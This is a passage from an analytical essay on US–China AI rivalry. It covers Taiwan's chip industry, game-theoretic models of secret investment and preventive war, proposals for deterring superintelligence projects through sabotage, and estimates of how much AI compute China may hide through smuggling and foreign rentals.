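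Loosening a technology bloc can mean letting members deal with the rival or selling more to the rival directly. Either should improve the rival's trade expectations but may also speed its rise. Loosening a defence pact has neither effect by itself, so a government could keep its defence pacts firm while easing chip controls, or weaken the pacts while tightening the controls. Under Copeland's theory, the second combination is the most worrying, because the rival would expect to lose access to technology just as attacking an American ally became less risky.

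### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most direct link between the technology blocs, an uncertain American commitment and the risk of war. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips and concentrates its most advanced production on the island. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and a 2005 Chinese law authorizes force if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing decides that peaceful unification is no longer possible.

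The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after recognizing the government in Beijing. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, American policy is to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to regard any use of force against it as of "grave concern". The act does not oblige the United States to fight. President Joe Biden said several times that the United States would fight, while his officials insisted that policy had not changed. In February 2025, President Donald Trump declined to say whether it would. Neither Pax Silica declaration changes this, whether or not Taiwan counts as a member.

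Craig Addison's *Silicon Shield* (2001) popularized the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. One reason is that a war would damage China's own economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7 per cent in the first year, compared with 6.7 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for the world. The other is that the United States needs the factories and would be reluctant to let China control them. Because everyone can see this dependence, it may make American intervention more believable than an ambiguous statement could.

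Taiwan's chip factories could also tempt China, but they would be difficult to exploit. Japan could restart the oil wells it captured in the Dutch East Indies in the Second World War, but a chip factory needs foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software, and thousands of skilled engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate.

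Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat would add little deterrence if China already expected the factories to be useless after an invasion, and carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's most valuable industry. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in 2023 that chips would probably not decide whether China invades, because its leaders care about Taiwan mainly for political reasons. China claimed the island and attacked territory held by its government long before Taiwan made chips.

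Export controls also weaken the shield. If China could buy TSMC's best AI chips, it would lose that supply by attacking Taiwan. The United States has blocked most of those sales, so China has less to lose and could hurt its rival by stopping production. A blockade might do this without destroying anything. But the United States would keep the chips it already has, and its stock of AI compute is about seven times China's, so stopping Taiwan's production would do more to keep the gap from widening than to close it. This would be a strong motive only if Chinese leaders believed that the next few years of AI development would be decisive. China would also risk losing the less advanced Taiwanese chips it still buys in large numbers for cars, phones and industrial equipment.

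Dependence on Taiwanese chips gives the United States a reason both to avoid a war over Taiwan and to join one if it starts. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and has announced plans to invest $165 billion there in total. As American production grows, Washington could become more willing to risk a war because the American economy would suffer less damage. It could also become less willing to fight for Taiwan, since the supply of chips would depend less on the island's survival.

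China might overestimate the second effect. In the earlier example, an attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 1/3. Suppose that American dependence on Taiwan puts the true chance at 0.8 and China's estimate at 0.5, so China does not attack. New factories in Arizona then lower the true chance only to 0.6, because the United States still has military and political reasons to defend the island, but they lower China's estimate to 0.3. China now attacks, with a 60 per cent chance of war with the United States.

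## How hidden investment affects the decision to attack

A government chooses whether to build a new weapon or a very large AI system, and it may be able to hide the work until its rivals can no longer stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions like these. In Fearon's and Powell's accounts of preventive war, by contrast, power shifts by itself, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro show that even a very large investment need not lead to war if rivals can see it, but that rivals who cannot see clearly may attack a state that has built nothing.

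### A model of secret investment

The model has a target, which can invest in new military capabilities, and a rival, which can attack to stop it. They divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The first period has three steps:

1. The target decides whether to invest, at a cost of k. The rival does not see the decision.
2. If the target has invested, the rival finds proof with probability p. If the target has not invested, the rival finds nothing.
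3. The rival either attacks or offers the target a share of the prize.

An attack destroys the target's investment. If the rival does not attack, a target that has invested is stronger in the second period and can claim more of the prize.

Let G be what the target gains in the second period from an investment that succeeds, discounted because it comes later. The rival loses the same amount. Let C be what the rival loses by attacking, which is the part of the prize that war destroys. War is possible only if all three of these conditions hold:

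- G > k, so the investment is worth its cost if the target gets away with it.
- G > C, so the rival would rather attack than let an investment it knows about succeed.
- (1 − p)G > k, so the investment is still worth its cost when the rival attacks on proof.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, investing raises the target's payoff from war from 0.3 to 0.6, the rival's payoff from war is 0.5, and k is 0.12. Then G is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.27, and C is 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The table shows what each side receives over the two periods.

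| Outcome | Target | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No investment, no attack | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| No investment, attack | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Investment, no attack | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Investment, attack | 0.45 | 1.13 |

If the rival is certain to find proof, it will attack whenever the target invests, because it gets 1.13 from attacking and 1.06 from not attacking. The target would then get 0.45 instead of 0.57, so it does not invest, and the rival has no reason to attack. A larger shift in power would make the rival's threat to attack more believable. In Powell's model, by contrast, a large enough shift causes war even when everyone expects the shift, because the rising power cannot choose to stop rising.

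If p is only 0.3, this arrangement breaks down. A target that expected an attack only on proof would invest, because it would escape attack 70 per cent of the time and investing would be worth 0.64 on average. Knowing this, the rival would attack even without proof. But if the rival always attacked, the target would not invest, to save the cost, and the attack would be pointless.

In equilibrium neither side can be predictable. Debs and Monteiro derive how often each acts:

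- The target invests with probability q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)G/C).
- A rival without proof makes a peaceful offer with probability r = k / ((1 − p)G), and otherwise attacks.
- The probability of war is 1 − (1 − qp)r.
- The share of wars that are mistaken, meaning that the target had not invested, is (1 − q)(1 − r) divided by the probability of war.

With p at 0.3, the target invests with probability 0.80 and war breaks out with probability 0.52. In about 14 per cent of the wars, the rival mistakenly attacks a target that has not invested, because finding no evidence of investment is not enough to reassure it. False alarms play no part in these attacks, since a target that has not invested never produces incriminating evidence in this model.

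Because governments do not decide on war at random, the probabilities are easier to interpret as how often war would occur across many similar rivalries, or as how uncertain each government is about what the other will do.

### Why partial transparency achieves little

The next table keeps the other numbers the same and varies the chance of finding proof.

| Chance of proof if the target invests (p) | Target invests | Attack on proof | Attack without proof | Total chance of war | Wars that are mistaken |
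|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0 | 56% | 56% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 24% | 28% | 52% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 43% | 6% | 49% | 3% |
| 0.55 | 86% | 48% | Under 1% | 48% | Under 1% |
| 0.56 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Up to the threshold, better visibility mainly replaces attacks based on suspicion with attacks based on proof. An inspection agreement that raised p from 0 to 0.5 would prevent most mistaken wars but cut the total risk of war only from 56 to 49 per cent. Raising p slightly more, to 0.56, would eliminate the risk, because investing would no longer be worthwhile even if the rival attacked only on proof.

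The target invests more often as visibility improves toward the threshold. A rival without proof is willing to attack only if it thinks there is at least a 74 per cent chance (C/G) that the target has invested. When proof is easier to find, failing to find it is more reassuring, so the target can invest more often before the rival's suspicion reaches 74 per cent.

The target also gains nothing from being transparent, because the rival makes the offers and leaves the target no more than it could get from war. The target receives 0.57 on average on either side of the threshold, while the rival's payoff rises from 1.13 to 1.33. A state in that position has little reason to admit inspectors unless its rival offers something in return.

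The threshold is much higher if the new capabilities last. Debs and Monteiro also analyze a game without a final period, in which a successful investment makes the target permanently stronger. With the same numbers, the threat to attack if proof is found would deter investment only if p were at least 0.96.

In the longer game, attacks that set the target back further are also more likely to be mistaken. When p is 0.3, 71 per cent of attacks hit a target that has not invested if an attack only stops the current attempt. The figure rises to 91 per cent if an attack also prevents investment in the next period, and to 97 per cent if it prevents investment for the next five. An attack with longer-lasting effects is worth making on weaker suspicion, so the target rarely risks investing and most attacks are mistaken. The rival attacks about 94 per cent of the time in all three cases, a rate far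 too high to use as a forecast.

The rival could instead try to pay the target not to invest. In this example, where an attack rules out investment for one more period, the target would want about 0.19 of the prize every period on top of its war payoff. The rival would pay at most 0.09, because above that it would do better by attacking.

### When the target has an ally

If the target has a defence pact that lowers the rival's war payoff from 0.5 to 0.4, C rises to 0.3, which is more than G. The rival would then not attack even if it had proof of the investment, so the target could invest openly.

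| | Pact (C = 0.3) | No pact (C = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility (p = 0.3) | Investment, no war | 80% chance of investment, 52% chance of war |
| Good visibility (p = 0.6) | Investment, no war | No investment, no war |

Ending the pact makes war much more likely if the rival cannot see what the target is building, but stops the investment without a war if the rival can see well enough. Loosening an alliance is therefore more dangerous when its members can hide what they build. The example leaves out wars that start for other reasons, which the pact might also prevent or spread.

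### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, after arguing that Saddam Hussein's government had weapons of mass destruction and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no such weapons and no consistent program to make them. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the kind of uncertainty in their model can explain the invasion.

They think the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 changed two of the quantities in the model. American leaders became less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time (a lower p). They also became more worried about the consequences of an Iraqi bomb, including that Iraq might give it to terrorists (a higher G). Iraq's quick defeat in 1991 suggested that C was low.

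North Korea was closer to having a nuclear weapon, but it could have done enormous damage to South Korea with ordinary artillery. A bomb would also have changed less there, because the United States already had few military options against North Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

The political scientist David Lake replied in the same exchange that American officials were not uncertain, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials could neither prove this nor rule it out. The two positions are closer than they seem, because in the model a rival that attacks without proof is already fairly confident that the target has invested.

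The inspections are a bigger problem for the model. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after almost four years away, and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. Visibility was improving when the United States attacked. The administration may have believed Iraq could still hide a program, or it may have made up its mind and stopped giving weight to new evidence, as Lake's account suggests.

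Lake also asked why Saddam did not do more to prove that he had disarmed. The model explains this poorly because its target does as well from war as from peace and so gains nothing from transparency, whereas Saddam lost power and then his life. Lake argues that Saddam wanted Iran and his opponents at home to believe he might still have the weapons. Debs and Monteiro object that he had been addressing these audiences for more than a decade without an invasion. The audiences therefore cannot explain the timing of the war, but they could still help explain why it remained so hard to tell whether Iraq had disarmed.

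Lake pointed out that the administration ignored the likely cost of governing Iraq after the invasion. In the worked example, C is actually 0.3. A rival that knows this will never attack, but one that thinks C is 0.2 may.

Debs and Monteiro opposed attacking Iran's nuclear program in 2013, partly because a limited strike would be costly and would not end the program. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026.

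### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote a private note about getting "plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and dropping one on Stalin. The United States was then the only nuclear power and knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. It did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that the Americans held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because they expected to have much more time. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. In this case the United States knew about the decision to build a bomb but misjudged how far the program had got.

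In Bas and Coe's model, a state has some chance in each period of acquiring a new technology, and its rival decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects. The logic resembles that of the earlier example of an alliance that takes time to form, where the target attacked only if the chance per period was above one-third. At that threshold, a government that put a rival's chance of getting the bomb at 0.2 a year would wait. If the true chance was 0.5, the rival would probably surprise it with a bomb within two years. Poor information can therefore prevent a war as well as cause a mistaken one.

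*Peaceful Uncertainty* extends this with a model in which states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. War is less common in this model than in standard ones because states account for their own uncertainty and keep updating their estimates. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, states are uncertain about something a rival may be deliberately hiding, so a government has less reason to trust what it has seen so far.

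The American misjudgment is only one explanation for the peace of the late 1940s. Other possible explanations are moral objections and lack of preparation. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. If C was higher than G, a more accurate estimate would have made no difference.

Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has a new technology. Such a war is more likely when one side has a much better chance of getting the technology first, and when both expect a war once one of them has it. Both conditions could apply to a race for superintelligence.

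### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.

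They describe possible actions in order of escalation, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, such as bribed or blackmailed insiders tampering with training data. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary.

The argument depends on AI projects being easy to see and easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

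In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM works only if an attack is worthwhile (G > C) and visibility is above the threshold. If attacks are worthwhile but visibility is below the threshold, some states will build in secret and their rivals will sometimes attack on suspicion. If attacks are not worthwhile, states will race without much fear of sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles, but this may have a drawback. In the model, if sabotage reduced C from 0.2 to 0.05 and p stayed at 0.3, the chance that the target invested would fall from 80 to 25 per cent and the chance of an attack from 52 to 41 per cent. But two-thirds of the attacks would then hit a state that was not building anything dangerous. The visibility needed for peace would stay the same, because it depends on k and G but not on C.

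Real attackers would also face false alarms, which the model leaves out. A large data centre might be training a superintelligence or serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. But a government that does not know it has been sabotaged will not learn to hold back. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might also enter a confrontation without realizing that cyberattacks had already weakened it.

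Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, say the case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that, on the same assumptions, a rival should see the project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking it. They allow three exceptions: the rival may not understand what is at stake, the project may stay secret, or the race may be so close that the rival expects to win. They think the project would be too large to hide. In Debs and Monteiro's model, secrecy would not be safe anyway, because a suspicious rival may attack without proof.

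Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Holding back is then better if the other state is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other state did.

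To build that much trust, states must be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think they could. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that they could not, because civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If visibility lowers the risk of attack only above some threshold, a moderately open race might bring all the dangers of speed and barely reduce that risk.

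### Would either power attack?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and the result would fall to 15 per cent if each were ten points lower or rise to 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

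One reason a state might never attack is that its leaders don't believe superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. He expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves, but predicting unprecedented effects is harder than observing a rival's technical progress.

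An attack might also fail, because the target could spread training across many sites or move it underground. Delaney thinks this would take a lot of time and money, and that computing power is currently concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough.

Doubts about superintelligence and doubts about sabotage together make an attack less likely. In the worked example, the rival attacks a known project only if G, multiplied by the probability that the project would deliver the expected advantage and by the probability that an attack would stop it, is greater than C. This requires the product of the two probabilities to exceed 74 per cent. If the rival sees a 90 per cent chance of the first and an 80 per cent chance of the second, the product is 72 per cent, so it does not attack.

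The most serious objection is the danger of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that a state might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

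These judgments depend largely on how long the advantage would last. Suppose the attacker would lose 20 in a nuclear war, twice the value of the whole prize forever. If G is 0.27, a chance of nuclear war of about 0.35 per cent is enough to deter the attack. If the advantage would be permanent and an attack would prevent it for good, the attacker has 2.7 at stake, and deterring it would take a 12.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. The attacker would also need much less certainty to justify attacking, since an 8 per cent chance of preventing such a loss would outweigh a C of 0.2.

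Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to bring a permanent military advantage. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon its rival could use, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon concludes that neither a panicked race nor a preemptive attack is justified, and that terrorists with access to more destructive weapons are a greater worry.

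If Fearon is right, the arguments for racing and for sabotage are both much weaker. But this would keep the peace only if governments agreed with him. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so the fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike could lead to war even if such a strike is impossible.

China may also find it hard to judge when to attack. Delaney suggests that the United States could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke an attack. If three steps each raised G by 0.09, no single step would justify an attack costing 0.2, but all three together would. If China foresaw the later steps, it might attack after the first. Uncertainty about how much expansion China would tolerate could also deter the United States from testing that limit, and China could start with minor sabotage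 to show that it was serious.

Mueller groups hiding and hardening AI facilities together as ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, they have different effects. Hardening can remove the rival's reason to attack. Hiding a facility also lowers p, which makes the rival more likely to attack on suspicion if it still thinks it can do enough damage.

### Showing restraint

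A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The strategy aims to make rivals less afraid of what will happen if the project succeeds, which lowers G. It does not require them to see more of what the United States is building.

The commitment problem is severe because the promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger. Patell and Guest note that the gains from breaking the promise might outweigh any penalty agreed beforehand. They also note that leaders' intentions could change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones.

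A public promise is a weak signal of restraint. If the United States would gain 100 by breaking the promise and lose 5 in reputation, an aggressive government would make the same promise as a restrained one and wait to break it. American voters might not want to punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states could do little to punish a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

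Patell and Guest consider measures that would make attacking other states harder. The United States could give its AI systems a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, or build hardware that prevents the systems from having certain capabilities. Delaney suggests that the systems might also have to block attempts to build successors that lack this rule, but doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. Rivals would need some way to check the measures, and inspecting the most advanced systems closely enough could expose their secrets.

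Restraint becomes more practical if rivals are unsure about the threat. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Suppose a rival attacks only if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is above 25 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American signals must convince it that the chance of misuse is below 25 per cent. If it instead sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, they need only convince it that the chance of misuse is below about 60 per cent.

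A rising power has reason to look cooperative while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so the dominant power learns little about its intentions from good behavior. Yoder finds in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment short of war can make such behavior more informative, because the rising power then has less to gain from pretending. By that reasoning, moderate chip controls might help the United States judge China's intentions, but they would also give China a reason to conceal how much computing power it has.

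## How much computing power a state can hide

Around the end of 2025, China probably had the use of AI compute equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, and more than half of it came from smuggled chips or rented data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached this figure by adding up every source of chips its researcher could find, and gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Researchers convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations a second they can perform.)

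| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Legal purchases and Chinese production are easier to count because chip companies report their sales. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need for the models they train and serve, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

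Hidden compute is computing power that a state can use while its rival either does not know it exists or cannot attribute it to that state. The rival may not know about smuggled chips or undeclared data centres. With rented chips, it may know where the data centre is but not whose models run there. Even a rival that counts every chip correctly could underestimate a state that has found more efficient ways to train models or has a strong model it has not released.

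### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is higher than ChinaTalk's and would be about a third of the compute inside China and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China. The first started from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Epoch reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000.

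Estimates of smuggling depend most on the share assumed to come to light. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, one concerning servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other chips bought by the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the alleged total. One Supermicro defendant has pleaded not guilty, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

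Trade records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

### Chips rented in other countries

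Most of the rentals are not secret. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several that the press has reported. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 chips. These arrangements were open, and they were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026 because American law restricted where companies could ship the chips but not who could use them over the internet.

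Nobody has published the total, however. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known project, the largest being ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor, and added an allowance for projects that reporters have not found. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a minimum and a maximum. Press reports imply that Chinese companies are renting at least 670,000 H100-equivalents, and at most they could be renting all of the roughly 9 million that are commercially available. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of this range.

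ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Tan's examples of Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that they can. But Tan thinks some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, require chips the user physically controls. Rented chips might therefore help a state train a military model in peacetime but be unavailable to run it in a war.

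On 16 November 2026 the United States changed its rules on remote access to advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply these chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s. INF Tech's Indonesian chips would exceed that limit several times over. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, they must also check who ultimately owns or controls their customers. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been trying to secure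 foreign capacity before the rule. Rentals may therefore have peaked just as the United States began to collect information on them.

### The accusation against Moonshot AI

A strong model can raise suspicions of hidden compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which almost matched the best American models, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that China's government rejected the allegations and that Moonshot did not respond to them.

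Outsiders cannot tell from Kimi K3's performance whether Moonshot had more chips than they thought. The company might have used its known chips more efficiently, or trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The US government accuses Moonshot and several other Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, which China also denies. The more a company gained from distillation, the fewer hidden chips it would have needed. An American official who attributed the whole result to hidden chips would overestimate how many China has.

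### Undeclared data centres

There is no comparable estimate for undeclared data centres. Adding one to ChinaTalk's total would count some chips twice, because any chips those sites bought legally are already in the sales figures. An undeclared site adds to the total only if it uses smuggled or Chinese-made chips that the estimates have missed.

China's own figures are very uncertain. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). This equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, as is common, but 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million. The gap between 1.6 million and 1.8 million could represent undeclared chips, but it is small compared with the uncertainty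 in both numbers.

An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so a data centre with 100,000 of them draws around 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. That much demand would stand out in a single district, but it is only about one part in 8,000 of China's electricity consumption.

### More from the same chips

Better training methods let a state get more from each chip, and photographs can't reveal them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compares language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. On that estimate, a state whose methods were secretly a year ahead would get 2.8 times as much from its chips as its rival assumed, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

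Progress may recently have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

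A developer can lower loss by using more compute or by finding better methods, so these figures do not show how much more OpenAI gets from each chip. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains together. If so, the new rate may not last.

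In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a 2024 change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have made earlier progress look slower than it was, but it cannot explain the fall in 2026.

Before OpenAI published these numbers, even a rival that tracked American data centres perfectly would have missed much of the change. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model stronger than any it has released. The company admitted that publishing the data gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Comparisons with other companies are difficult because the loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text. Microsoft could compare one of its own models directly only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text the same way.

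### Compared with the known total

The next table adds each kind of Chinese compute in turn. It assumes that the United States has 72 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million.

| Compute counted for China | Millions of H100-equivalents | Ratio to the American total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 0.13 |
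| The same plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Top of ChinaTalk's range | 4.8 | 0.33 |

Smuggling and rentals roughly double China's compute but leave it far from parity, which is usually defined as 80 percent of the dominant power's capability. China would reach parity only at King's upper limit, if Chinese companies rented all 9 million available H100-equivalents. It would then have access to more than half of the world's AI compute.

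A secret lead in training methods could matter more than smuggling or rentals. If Chinese developers were a year ahead, their 2.8 million H100-equivalents would do the work of about 8 million, raising the ratio to 0.56. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, it would reach 0.94. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, so a hidden lead of this size is unlikely. A chip count is more likely to understate American strength than Chinese strength.

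### How outsiders detect compute

Researchers and governments can look for hidden computing power by tracking chips, searching for the buildings that house them, or learning from people who know about the project. They can track chips by comparing what a company bought with what it has. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The Tech Portal mentions reports that American officials also hid trackers in some shipments.

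Satellite images show large data centres under construction, and analysts can estimate a site's eventual power use from its cooling equipment and electrical connections. To learn what the chips inside are computing, a rival needs intercepted communications, informants or an inspection. Tan points out that American law allows the government to collect information on foreign customers from American cloud companies. Chinese companies may prefer data centres in third countries for this reason.

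Finding nothing is more reassuring when the search was a good one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project. If a search that would detect half of such projects finds nothing, the chance falls to 25 per cent. If the search would detect only a fifth of them, the chance falls only to 35 per cent.

Studies published in 2025 give reason for cautious optimism about verifying agreements that both sides accept. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. However, nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification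 for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify several kinds of AI agreement if they prepared.

Most of these methods work best where inspectors already know that the chips exist. A device attached to a chip can confirm that a declared data centre follows the rules, but it reveals little about undeclared ones. Chip records and informants are more useful for those, and also more useful before a state has accumulated a large stock of untracked chips, since a later agreement would have to account for every one of them.

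### When inspection reveals targets

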